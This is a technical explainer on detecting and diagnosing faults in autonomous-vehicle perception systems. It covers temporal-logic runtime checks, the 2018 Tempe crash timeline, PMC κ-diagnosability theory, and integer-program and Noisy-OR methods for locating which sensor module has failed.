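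TQTL also grades how clearly a sequence passes or fails. The grade of "P > 0.7" is P − 0.7. "And" takes the smaller of two grades, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If X then Y" counts as "not X, or Y". The grade of the whole sequence is the lowest grade of any frame, which is 0.01 for sequence A and −0.04 for sequence B. The −0.04 comes from frame 1, where the probability was 0.04 above the level at which the rule starts to apply. The probability falls in the same way for both cyclists, so whether a sequence passes here depends mostly on where the designer set the thresholds.

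*Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) points out that the rule needs no ground truth. A robot could therefore check it while driving. It can detect a violation as soon as one frame breaks the rule, but must wait five frames to confirm a pass.

Fainekos and colleagues ran the rule on KITTI, a public set of street recordings from Karlsruhe, with the neural network SqueezeDet as the detector. The rule failed because in frames 84 and 85 the network detected a pedestrian at the cyclist's position instead of a cyclist. If the software that predicts movements can tolerate such a switch, the designers can relax the rule to accept a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was.

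In that experiment, people matched the objects between frames by hand. A robot must rely on its tracking module, which can also fail. If the tracker gives the cyclist a new identity halfway across a junction, the rule treats her as one object that vanished and another that appeared.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds geometry to TQTL in a language called Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. The language can express rules about regions of space, for example that every three-dimensional box around an object must contain at least one lidar point, or that objects must not jump across the scene between frames. Some of these rules also depend on tracking to assign identities correctly, but others, such as the lidar rule, do not. The paper's software checks recordings after a drive, and it found inconsistent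 labels in public driving datasets, where the labels are meant to serve as ground truth.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built *PerceMon*, a tool that checks rules during a drive and keeps only as many recent frames in memory as each rule requires. They connected it to a driving simulator and tested two rules. The first requires any object detected with a probability above 0.8, and not close to the edge of the image, to have been present in the previous frame with a probability above 0.7. The second requires an object's bounding box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, checking each rule took at most about 0.6 milliseconds per frame, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule compares at once. The experiments measured the tool's speed but not how many detector errors it caught.

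The rule about the previous frame checks each object in the current frame against the earlier one, so it misses objects that disappear. If the detector loses a pedestrian for good, there is no object to check and no alarm. If it loses her for one frame, the alarm comes only when she reappears. The rule also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. To catch disappearances, a designer would have to add a rule that checks each object in the earlier frame against the current one.

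The overlap rule has a different problem. As printed, its formula is true if the previous frame contains any object with a different identity, so it could hardly ever fail on a busy street. The intended rule was clearly stricter, and writing it in formal notation did not prevent the mistake.

Programmers can also write such checks as ordinary code. Daniel Kang and colleagues call them model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). An assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, with 0 for no problem. A typical one checks for flicker, where a car appears, vanishes and soon reappears. Antonante and colleagues object that such assertions constrain the output of one module and miss the chance to compare several. This is true of the flicker check, but Kang and colleagues also wrote an assertion that compares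 lidar detections with camera detections.

Engineers can also train a monitor to use data from several points in time instead of writing rules. The lidar monitor TRIM uses four successive scans, but the extra scans helped only a little. TRIM learns from the detector's internal features, so this small gain doesn't show how much an explicit rule about objects would add.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Its sensors had detected her. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the failure was that the perception system could not settle on one class for her and therefore could not predict her path. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline in its 2019 report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System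 and Pedestrian*:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
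| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary while she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

Several rules would have raised an alarm, at different times before impact. The class test for paired obstacles could have failed at 5.2 seconds, if the radar was still reporting a vehicle when the lidar reported "other". Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose that every new object should receive a class within 1 second and keep it until it disappears. If "other" counts as a class, the lidar's results broke this rule at 4.2 seconds. If "other" means "not yet classified", the object received its class after exactly 1 second, and the alarm would have come when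 the lidar first switched back to "other", at 3.8 seconds before impact or soon after. The cyclist rule could not have applied until 2.6 seconds before impact. If the probability was high enough for the rule to apply, the first violation would have come at 1.5 seconds.

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. With brakes as strong as in the deer scenario, it needed about 33 metres to stop. An alarm 3.8 seconds before the impact left about 76 metres, which was enough even with a slow response. At 1.5 seconds, 30 metres remained, and immediate full braking would have slowed the car to about 6 metres per second before the impact.

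The early alarms are useful only if the same rules raise few alarms in ordinary driving, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In the KITTI recordings, SqueezeDet changed its label for a cyclist to pedestrian during an uneventful drive. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that detectors often lose an object for a frame or report it with much lower confidence. These examples show that such violations happen, but not how many occur per hour. A car that braked hard for each one could be dangerous to the traffic behind it.

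Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule so that an object needs the right class in only four of every five frames. Whether the relaxed rule would have detected the trouble in Tempe depends on how long each label lasted between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and the timeline doesn't list the individual switches. Another option is to act only on serious alarms, but the lane-based severity level from the truck simulations would have worked badly here because the woman was not in the car's lane until about the last 1.5 seconds. Until then, every alarm about her would have had low severity, like the many harmless ones in the simulation.

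A better measure of severity would use her direction of travel. To calculate it, the monitor would need its own record of her positions that continued when her classification changed. This record would have shown a single object moving towards the car's lane for several seconds.

Some plausible rules would have made things worse. Antonante and colleagues mention a check that a pedestrian's box lies in a sensible part of the map, such as a pavement and not the middle of a highway. If the system had correctly classed the woman as a pedestrian, this check would have marked that classification as suspicious. People sometimes walk where they are not supposed to, and a rule about where they belong can't distinguish this from a perception error.

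### Certificates for geometric algorithms

Some modules can check part of their output by mathematical proof. For example, a lidar can measure a car's motion by matching points between two successive scans and finding the movement that best aligns them. There are always some wrong matches, so the algorithm has to choose which to use. A standard algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall.

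A certifiable algorithm returns a solution and also tries to prove that no better one exists. It replaces the hard problem with an easier one that allows all the original solutions and some extra ones. The lowest objective value in the easier problem is therefore a lower bound on the lowest value in the original. If the algorithm's solution reaches that bound, no better solution exists. If its value is higher, the proof fails, although the solution may still be the best one. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) applies this idea to matching three-dimensional points. It finds scale, rotation and translation in turn, and a fast version certifies the rotation step in milliseconds.

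The best solution can still be wrong, as an invented one-dimensional example shows. A car moves forward 0.5 metres between two scans while a bus drives alongside at the same speed. The lidar matches seven points: three on a wall, which indicate a movement of 0.5 metres, and four on the bus, which indicate a movement of 0. As in TEASER, each point adds its squared error to a total, but only up to a limit, so that bad matches can't dominate. Here the limit is 0.04. The answer "0.5 metres" gives a total of 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and the answer "0 metres" gives 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. No other answer gives a lower total, so the algorithm can prove that 0 is the best solution, and it wrongly estimates that the car is standing still.

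The proof is valid, but it shows only that the algorithm found the optimal estimate given its matches, most of which were misleading. It doesn't show that the estimate of the car is correct. Yang and colleagues also bound the estimate's error, but the bounds depend on assumptions about the matches that a robot can't fully check while driving.

For this reason, Antonante and colleagues treat "suboptimal solution" and "wrong relative pose" (position and direction) as separate failure modes. The certificate tests for a suboptimal solution, while a separate test for a wrong pose checks whether the vehicle could have made the estimated movement. That second test works well in the bus example if the scans are a tenth of a second apart. The car had been moving at 5 metres per second, so stopping between one scan and the next would take a deceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about eight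 times what the brakes in the deer scenario could manage.

### When the sensors are wrong together

The main objection to consistency checks is that two outputs can agree and both be wrong, as when two classifiers trained on similar data make the same mistake. This limits how many faults a system can identify, however many tests it runs.

Even a rare shared cause of failure can make two sensors fail together much more often. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 400. But if 1 pedestrian in 100 is in conditions where neither sensor can detect them, both miss at least 1 in 100, which is at least four times as many. Testing each sensor separately would show the same 5% miss rate in both cases.

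The usual solution is to compare sensors that work on different physical principles. Darkness degrades a camera much more than a lidar, which supplies its own light. Thick fog can degrade both but leave a radar working. In the simulated deer scenario, the monitor's alarm depended entirely on the radar.

The same scenario also shows a limit of this reply, because the camera and the lidar both missed the deer at close range even though they work on different principles. In Apollo, neural networks process the data from both, whereas the radar has a built-in detector. Perhaps neither network had learned to recognize deer, in which case the shared cause was the training rather than the sensors. Simpler processing of the lidar data, such as a check for any solid object above the road surface, might then have found the deer without recognizing it.

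Agreement between two outputs is weaker evidence that they are correct when they share an input or a component. For example, Apollo's fusion module uses the camera's obstacle list, so agreement between the fused list and the camera's list is weaker evidence than agreement between the camera and the radar. Two sensors that rely on the same faulty clock can also place an obstacle in the same wrong position.

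## Diagnosability and how many faults can be told apart

Each of a monitor's consistency checks returns PASS or FAIL. The monitor can work out what has failed if only one set of faults could have produced those results. Otherwise, even a perfect algorithm would have to guess. Designers can calculate how many faults a robot's checks can tell apart before they deploy it, using a theory that began with computer hardware in the 1960s.

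### Processors that test one another

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) expected the next generation of computers to consist of chips that could test one another. But a chip that tests others may also be broken. The journal version followed in 1967, and engineers call their model PMC, after the inventors' initials.

In the PMC model, each unit of a system is either sound or faulty. A sound unit reports 0 when it tests a sound unit and 1 when it tests a faulty one. A faulty unit may report either value, whatever the state of the unit it tests. The full list of test results is called the syndrome.

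Their first example has five units in a ring, each testing the next. If only unit 1 is faulty, units 2, 3 and 4 each test a sound unit and report 0, while unit 5 tests unit 1 and reports 1. Because unit 1 is faulty, its report on unit 2 could be 0 or 1, written x. Listed in order from unit 1, the reports give the syndrome x0001. If at most one unit is faulty, this syndrome shows that it is unit 1.

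If two units may be faulty, the ring cannot always identify which ones are. When units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 1's report on unit 2 and unit 2's report on unit 3 are unreliable, so the syndrome is xx001. The syndrome 00001 could therefore come from faults in both units or from a fault in unit 1 alone. Unit 1 is certainly faulty, but the results don't show whether unit 2 is.

Identifying one faulty unit may be enough for a technician, who can replace it and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues call a system sequentially diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies at least one faulty unit, and they show that the ring of five has this property for up to two faults. A moving car has no technician on board, so the perception literature uses their stricter definition. A system is κ-diagnosable if every syndrome identifies all the faulty units, provided there are at most κ of them.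 The ring of five is 1-diagnosable.

The proviso matters because the results cannot always confirm it. If all five units in the ring report 0, either every unit is sound or every unit is faulty. Calling the system healthy then assumes that five simultaneous faults won't happen.

### Three conditions for κ-diagnosability

Preparata and colleagues found two conditions that any κ-diagnosable system must meet. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that these are sufficient if no two units test each other, and they also solved the general case. As Antonante and colleagues state the result in their 2021 paper, a system of n units is κ-diagnosable if and only if:

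1. n ≥ 2κ + 1.
2. Every unit has at least κ testers.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, and every group X of n − 2κ + p units, the units in X test more than p units outside X.

The first condition requires a majority of sound units. If two of four units are faulty, the faulty pair may report each other as sound and the other two as faulty, just as the sound pair does. The syndrome would be the same if the other pair were faulty, so four units can never be 2-diagnosable, however many tests they run.

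The second condition ensures that a faulty unit always has at least one sound tester. If a unit has fewer than κ testers, they could all be faulty, making their reports about it useless, and the unit itself could also be faulty without exceeding the limit of κ faults.

The third condition ensures that some test can decide between two rival explanations of the same syndrome, each with κ faulty units. Suppose p units are faulty in both explanations, and let X be the n − 2κ + p units that are sound in both. A test can decide between the explanations only if the tester is in X and the tested unit is faulty in exactly one of them. If the units in X test more than p units outside X, those tested units can't all be faulty in both explanations, so at least one test is decisive.

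The third condition is needed because the first two can hold even when a single fault can't be identified. Suppose A and B test each other, and C and D test each other. With four units and one tester for each, the first two conditions allow κ = 1. But if A and B each report the other as faulty, either could be the faulty one, and C and D test neither of them. The third condition excludes this case because the group X = {C, D} tests no unit outside itself.

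The same problem can be hard to see in a larger system. In a 2020 version of their paper, Antonante and colleagues analyse a car's localization system with 11 modules. The system is only 1-diagnosable, although every module has at least two testers, which suggests κ = 2. One module estimates the car's position from satellite data and another estimates it from a map. Each is tested only by the other and by the module that fuses all the estimates. If the fusion module has failed and the two position modules report each other as faulty, the remaining eight modules cannot show which report is correct.

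Adding tests can raise κ, up to a limit set by the number of units. If each unit in the ring of five tests the next two units instead of one, there are ten tests and the system becomes 2-diagnosable. Preparata and colleagues call this design optimal because it uses the fewest possible units and the fewest possible testers per unit.

Checking the third condition by brute force means examining every group of the relevant sizes, which soon becomes slow as n grows. Faster methods exist. In their survey *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, Thulasiraman and Su credit Gregory Sullivan with an algorithm that finds the largest κ in polynomial time, so the work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the system.

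### From processors to lists of obstacles

The processors in the PMC model all perform the same computation, while a camera detector and a lidar detector process different data in different ways. In 2021 Antonante and colleagues nevertheless applied the model to perception, treating modules as units and consistency checks as tests. A PMC test has a direction, from tester to tested, but a comparison of two lists does not, so they gave each comparison an arbitrary direction. This choice is cautious because the PMC model allows a faulty tester to pass or fail a working unit, whereas a good comparison of a wrong list with a right one should fail whichever module counts as the tester. If the comparisons are that good, the true κ may be higher than the calculated one, but not lower.

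Their 2022 paper replaces whole units with failure modes. The nodes of the diagnostic graph are failure modes and relations, and the graph is bipartite, meaning each line joins a failure mode to a relation. Most relations are tests, each joined to the failure modes in its scope, which are the ones it is supposed to check. Other relations record what the designers already know, for example that two failure modes exclude each other, or that an error in an output implies a failure in the module that produced it.

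This representation can include tests that don't compare two things. A check that a lidar scan contains enough distinctive points has one failure mode in its scope, and a check on a fused estimate may have several. Designers can also add a single network's uncertainty monitor as a test.

Antonante and colleagues then restate κ-diagnosability in terms of syndromes. For a set A of active failure modes, let syndrome(A) be the set of all syndromes that A could produce. A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if and only if, for any two different sets A and B with at most κ failure modes each,

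syndrome(A) ∩ syndrome(B) = ∅

The two sets must have no syndrome in common, because a monitor that receives a shared syndrome cannot determine which set is active. If no two sets share a syndrome, the monitor could in principle identify the faults by looking up each syndrome in a table.

### Two, three and four detectors

In the pedestrian crossing example, we can treat each detector's list as either right or wrong. A comparison passes if both lists are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, it may pass or fail, depending on whether they contain the same error. Thulasiraman and Su call this the comparison model.

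With only a camera and a lidar, the system has a single test, which fails if either sensor's list is wrong. The two faults produce the same syndrome, so κ = 0.

Adding a radar gives three lists and three comparisons:

| Wrong lists | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Camera | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| Lidar | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| Radar | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
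| Camera and lidar, with the same error | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
| All three, with the same error | PASS | PASS | PASS |

The first four rows are all different, so the system can identify any single fault and κ = 1. The fifth row is identical to the fourth. If the camera and the lidar both miss the pedestrian and the radar detects her, the results are the same as if the radar had reported someone who wasn't there. A monitor that chooses the explanation with the fewest faults will identify the radar as faulty, and a car that acts on this diagnosis will discard the only correct list. If all three sensors miss her, the monitor detects no fault.

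Two comparisons would be enough to identify a single fault among three lists. Without the lidar–radar test, the rows for a wrong camera, lidar or radar list still differ. The third comparison helps when two lists are wrong in different ways, because all three tests then fail, which no single fault could cause.

A fourth list, perhaps from a second camera, doesn't raise κ, since identifying two faults requires at least five lists. If two of the four lists contain the same error, the lists split into two pairs that agree internally and contradict each other. The fourth list still helps because this even split can't be mistaken for a single fault. The monitor can detect that at least two lists are wrong, but not which ones, and the car can slow down without having discarded good data. If three lists contain the same error, the one correct list still looks faulty.

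All this assumes that the lists can fail separately, which is doubtful when one depends on another. In the running example, Antonante and colleagues compare the camera list with the lidar list and with the fused list, and both tests fail. They show that if at most two failure modes are active, the camera detector must have failed and its list must be wrong. They count a module and its output as separate failure modes, so the limit of two amounts to one faulty detector.

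This result depends on the assumption that the fusion module can produce a correct list from a wrong input. Suppose instead that the camera misses the pedestrian and the fusion module repeats the mistake. The camera list then disagrees with the lidar list but agrees with the fused list. A fault in the lidar alone would produce the same results, so the explanation with the fewest faults is that the lidar failed. Similarly, in the simulated localization tests of 2021, bad satellite readings also corrupted the fused position, which made two faults in a system that could identify only one.

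### Ways to relax the limit

Extra sensors are expensive, and a robot may not need to know exactly which outputs are wrong. Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, study systems in which up to t units may be faulty and the syndrome narrows the faults down to at most t + 1 suspects. In the ring of five, for example, with up to two faults, the syndrome 00001 leaves units 1 and 2 as the suspects, at least one of which is faulty. Thulasiraman and Su report that the permitted number of faults can double, with the same density of tests, if the diagnosis may return a set of suspects no larger than that number. A robot can use such a result if it can ignore every suspect and rely on the remaining units.

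Another approach assumes that some combinations of faults never occur, such as all of a processor's neighbours being faulty at once. A network can then identify more faults, because fewer rival explanations remain. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) extends this theory by studying sets of faulty processors whose removal would split a network into pieces, at least two of them containing a loop.

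Such restrictions are reasonable for processors that break independently in a large network, but much harder to justify for a robot's sensors. Fog can affect every optical sensor on a car at once, and an assumption that rules out this combination would exclude exactly the case designers should worry about.

### How reliable a test must be

The calculation of κ also depends on what each test is assumed to guarantee. Antonante and colleagues define three kinds of deterministic test in their 2022 paper. For a comparison of two lists, each of which may be wrong, they work as follows:

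| Number of wrong lists | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| 1 | FAIL | FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| 2 | FAIL | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |

An OR test fails whenever any failure mode in its scope is active. Comparisons can't reach this ideal, because two lists with the same error agree. A Weak-OR test allows for this by treating the result as unreliable when every failure mode in its scope is active. The paper's printed formula for Weak-OR swaps PASS and FAIL, so the test fails when nothing is wrong, but the explanation beside it makes the intended meaning clear. For two lists, Weak-OR is the comparison model from the crossing example. The paper's version of the three conditions assumes tests of this kind.

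A Weaker-OR test is guaranteed to pass when no failure mode in its scope is active. If any is active, the test may pass or fail. Antonante and colleagues describe this kind of test as the easiest to build.

Weaker-OR tests always give κ = 0. If no failure mode is active, every test passes. If only one failure mode f is active, the tests that check f may pass or fail and all others pass, so "all PASS" is still a possible syndrome. The empty set and {f} can therefore produce the same syndrome, and by the lemma the system isn't even 1-diagnosable. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because they may all pass too. Knowing which failures can occur together doesn't help either, unless it implies that no fault can occur alone.

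In its experiments, the paper assumes Weaker-OR tests for its deterministic method, which looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. Under that assumption, the theory doesn't guarantee that the method will identify even a single fault. When every test passes, the smallest explanation is always "no fault", even if something has failed. The accuracy that Antonante and colleagues measured is still useful evidence about the tests and simulated scenes they used, but the diagnosability theorems don't support extending it to others.

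The weaker assumption was probably more realistic, as a made-up example with their position test shows. A position counts as faulty if it is more than 2.5 metres from the truth, the same distance as the test's threshold. Suppose the camera places a pedestrian at 0 metres along the road from a fixed point, the radar at 1.5 metres and the lidar at 3 metres. The camera–lidar test fails, and the other two pass.

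If the pedestrian is really at 0 metres, the lidar is faulty and the radar is not. Under the Weak-OR model, the lidar–radar test should then have failed, but it passed. Weaker-OR allows for this. If she is at 1.5 metres, no position is off by more than 1.5 metres and nothing is faulty, yet the camera–lidar test failed. None of the three models allows for such a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore also describe tests by their probabilities of detecting a fault and of raising a false alarm.

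In the running example's graph, no test checks a module directly. The second condition requires every failure mode, including those of modules, to have at least κ tests, so the conditions cannot certify any κ above 0 for this graph. To diagnose a module, the designers have to link it to its output, for example by assuming that the output is wrong exactly when the module has failed. If that assumption is false, the diagnosis of the module may be wrong too.

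### Adding time

A monitor can collect more evidence without adding sensors by keeping earlier outputs. In a temporal diagnostic graph, each module or output appears once for every time step, and extra tests compare outputs from different steps.

Comparing detections over time helps even with only two detectors. With camera and lidar lists from two successive moments, the monitor can compare the two lists at each moment and each detector's list with its own previous one, which gives four tests. Suppose the camera finds the pedestrian at the first moment and misses her at the second. The camera's second list then disagrees with the lidar's second list and with the camera's own first list. No other single fault produces this pair of failures, so the monitor can identify the camera as the source. κ therefore rises from 0 at a single moment to 1 over two moments.

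Suppose the camera misses her both times. The camera and lidar disagree at both moments, while each detector's two outputs agree with each other. The results would be the same if the lidar had instead reported a non-existent person both times. The second moment therefore doesn't help show which detector is wrong, because a detector that repeats an error is consistent with itself.

A longer memory can make the diagnosis correct if it reaches back to before the error began. If the memory covers three moments, and the camera is right at the first and wrong at the next two, blaming the camera requires two wrong lists. Blaming the lidar requires four. The lidar's three lists agree with one another, so all three would have to be wrong, and so would the camera's first list, which agrees with them. The explanation with fewer wrong lists is the correct one here. Once the first moment drops out of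 the monitor's memory, the explanations are tied again, at two wrong lists each.

Antonante and colleagues prove that a temporal graph is at least as diagnosable as the least diagnosable of the graphs it combines. If each step is κ-diagnosable and the whole period contains at most κ faults, then no step contains more than κ, so the monitor can identify the faults step by step, and tests across time can only add information. In the 2021 obstacle system, which compares lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion module, κ was 1 for a single moment and 2 for two successive moments.

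A fault that persists counts once for every step, so these larger numbers do not necessarily mean that more faulty modules can be identified. In an example from the 2020 version, three modules publish 100 times a second. Each moment is 1-diagnosable, and three linked moments are 3-diagnosable. One module that is wrong at all three moments accounts for all three faults, so the guarantee still covers only one persistently faulty module.

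More generally, n modules over K steps give nK nodes, and m modules that fail at every step account for mK faults. The first condition then requires nK ≥ 2mK + 1, so m must be less than n/2. This is the same majority limit as for a single moment, however large K is. Temporal graphs are therefore good for identifying brief errors and for catching lasting ones as they begin, but they can't replace an additional independent sensor if a camera has never been able to recognize the object in front of it.

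### Faults as hidden events

"Diagnosability" has another meaning in the theory of discrete-event systems, which describes a machine by a finite set of states and the events that move it between them. Some events are observable and others, including faults, are not. The machine is diagnosable if an observer can always detect a fault within finitely many events after it happens. Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced this definition in 1995.

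For example, suppose a camera module repeatedly sends two images and then a self-check signal. After a hidden fault, it sends only images. Normal operation never produces three images in a row, so the observer will detect the fault within three events. If the faulty module kept sending the signal on schedule, its output would always look normal and the fault would not be diagnosable.

*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) distinguishes diagnosability from isolatability, which is the ability to tell what type of fault has occurred. If an overheated chip and a software crash both stop the self-check signal and have no other visible effect, the observer can detect that something has happened but can't tell which fault caused it. In perception monitoring, the same distinction is made between detection and identification.

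Diagnosing a fault within finitely many steps may still take too long for a robot. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes immediate, bounded and eventual diagnosability. Suppose the faulty camera module can complete any number of normal cycles before its signal stops. The observer will eventually learn of the fault, but there is no upper bound on the number of steps this takes. For a car approaching a crossing, only a bound shorter than the available warning time is useful.

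κ-diagnosability concerns how many faults a given set of test results can distinguish, while discrete-event diagnosability concerns whether a long enough sequence of events will reveal a hidden fault. The 2023 paper, for instance, assumes that no sequence contains more than one type of fault. The discrete-event approach also needs a model of everything the machine can do, with and without faults. Such a model is realistic for a sensor's start-up procedure, but much less so for the contents of a camera image of a busy street.

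### Comparing a system with a model of itself

Raymond Reiter and, separately, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams developed consistency-based diagnosis in 1987. Engineers model how each component should behave, then compare the system's predicted output with its actual output. If the two differ, they look for a set of components whose failure would explain the difference. Antonante and colleagues describe de Kleer and Williams's method as a search for the smallest such set, using intermediate results from each component.

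For example, suppose a simple program calculates how far a robot has travelled. Component A multiplies the number of wheel turns by 2 metres, and component B adds a starting position of 5 metres. After 10 turns the output should be 25 metres, but it is 27. A and B can't both be working, and a fault in either one would explain the result. Reading A's output shows which one is at fault. If it is 20, A worked correctly and B is at fault. If it is 22, A is at fault, because B correctly added 5.

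This diagnosis depended on knowing the right answer at each stage. It didn't require a maximum number of faults set in advance, and there was no second program to compare with. An engineer can write down what a multiplication should produce, but not what list of obstacles a neural network should produce from a given image. A model that could predict the correct list would be a better detector, and the robot could use it instead. This is why Antonante and colleagues treat modules as black boxes and compare their outputs with one another, although their deterministic method still looks for the smallest explanation.

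### Missing results and noisy measurements

So far we have assumed that every test returns a result. On a real robot, modules run at different rates, and some results arrive late or not at all. In the ring of five, if unit 5's report on unit 1 is lost, there is no other test of unit 1. If unit 1 is faulty and reports 0, the four remaining results are all 0, just as they would be if every unit were sound.

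*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) studies the diagnosis of network faults from incomplete evidence. It represents observations, symptoms and possible causes as points in a graph and asks whether the recorded evidence forms one connected cluster that reaches a possible cause. It argues that no method can confidently identify the cause if the evidence stays in separate fragments. Similarly, a perception module that shares no tests with the others is a separate fragment. A monitor needs more than a connected graph, however, as the example of the camera and lidar at the crossing shows.

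Noise can also make two faults impossible to tell apart when their effects are different but too similar. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) measures diagnosability as a distance rather than a yes-or-no property. For each possible fault, a model predicts the measurements the robot should receive over the next N steps. Diagnosability is the average gap between the predictions for the true fault and those for the most similar alternative. If the gap is zero, at least one wrong hypothesis fits the measurements as well as the right one.

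The size of this gap depends on what the robot does. Suppose a lidar either adds 0.5 metres to every distance or stretches every distance by 5%. For a wall 10 metres away, both faults produce a reading of 10.5 metres, and the robot can't tell them apart however long it stays there. For a wall 40 metres away, the readings are 40.5 and 42 metres. A robot that knows its position from another source could therefore tell the faults apart by driving to a place where their effects differ.

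The paper proves that the robot will eventually settle on the true fault if the gap is large enough and certain other conditions hold, including that the true fault is among the hypotheses. If the lidar's problem is a bent mounting and nobody listed that as a hypothesis, the robot may still become confident in whichever listed fault fits best.

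## Working out which module has failed

Even when the test results are enough to identify the faults, a monitor needs a method for doing so, and on a moving robot that method has to finish within milliseconds. Antonante and colleagues (2022) try three methods: finding the smallest set of faults that explains the results, finding the most probable set, and training a neural network on labelled failures. All three rely on the same test results, so none of them can distinguish between sets of faults that produce identical results.

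### The smallest set of faults

In the running example, one test compares the camera list with the lidar list, and another compares the camera list with the fused list. Let C, L and F be 1 if the camera detector, the lidar detector and the fusion module have failed, and 0 otherwise. Let c, l and f be the same for their lists. The monitor solves an integer program, which means that it looks for the whole numbers that make a total as small as possible within certain constraints. Here it minimizes

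C + L + F + c + l + f

subject to:

- c + l ≥ 1, if the camera–lidar test fails
- c + f ≥ 1, if the camera–fused test fails
- C ≥ c, L ≥ l and F ≥ f

If a test fails, at least one of the two lists is wrong, and any module that produced a wrong list has failed. A passed test adds no constraint, because Antonante and colleagues assume for this method that a test can pass even when something is wrong.

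Suppose both tests fail. Setting c = 1 accounts for both failures and requires C = 1, for a total of 2. If c = 0, then l and f must both be 1, which requires L = F = 1, for a total of 4. The explanation with the smallest total is that the camera detector failed and its list is wrong.

If only the camera–lidar test fails, blaming the camera and blaming the lidar each carry a penalty of 2, and an ordinary solver returns just one of these tied explanations. Antonante and colleagues mention that another technique, constraint programming, can find every solution. A robot given both explanations could treat the camera's and the lidar's lists as unreliable instead of arbitrarily picking one to reject.

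Treating the passed test as reliable would break the tie, because any diagnosis that included a camera fault would then have to include a fusion module fault too, at a penalty of 4. The program would identify the lidar as faulty, which is wrong if the fusion module has reproduced the camera's error.

In the Apollo experiments, each list has three failure modes and each module has one, so the constraint for a module is C ≥ (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3. If any of the three failures is active, the right-hand side is positive and C must be 1. Without the division by three, two or more active failures would push the right-hand side above 1, and no value of C could satisfy the constraint.

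Large integer programs can take very long to solve, but Antonante and colleagues expect tens to hundreds of failure modes, which standard software can handle. A more serious weakness is that the method gives every fault the same weight, so a camera error that happens every few minutes counts as much as a radar error that happens once a year.

### Unreliable tests and the Noisy-OR formula

Probabilities can represent both how often a part fails and how far a test can be trusted. Antonante and colleagues describe each test with a formula called Noisy-OR. For each failure mode i that the test checks, let xᵢ be 1 if the failure is active and 0 if it is not. Let dᵢ be the probability that the test detects the failure, and aᵢ the probability that it raises a false alarm for that failure mode. Then:

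Pr(PASS) = ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^xᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ)

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the factors for all the failure modes. The exponents make each factor 1 − dᵢ if the failure is active and 1 − aᵢ if it is inactive. The probability of FAIL is 1 − Pr(PASS).

Suppose the camera and lidar lists are each wrong 2% of the time, independently, with d = 0.9 and a = 0.05 for both. If neither list is wrong, the test passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it still fails 9.75% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each case by its chance of producing FAIL shows what a failed comparison means:

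| Wrong lists | Probability beforehand | Chance of FAIL | Product | Probability after FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9604 | 0.0975 | 0.0936 | 72.3% |
| Camera only | 0.0196 | 0.905 | 0.0177 | 13.7% |
| Lidar only | 0.0196 | 0.905 | 0.0177 | 13.7% |
| Both | 0.0004 | 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.3% |

The most probable explanation is a false alarm, because false alarms are more common than faults. A monitor that reports only the most probable explanation would therefore report no fault, even though there is a 28% chance that a list is wrong. If that error could be a missed pedestrian, the robot may need to respond anyway.

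The answer depends heavily on how common faults are. Antonante and colleagues trained their methods on a balanced dataset, in which 675 of 1,320 samples contained a failure. The two-list example would have about the same share of samples with a failure if each list were wrong 30% of the time instead of 2%, and a failed comparison would then leave only a 9% chance that nothing is wrong. A monitor that learns its failure rates from such data could diagnose module failures far too readily in ordinary driving, unless engineers correct the rates.

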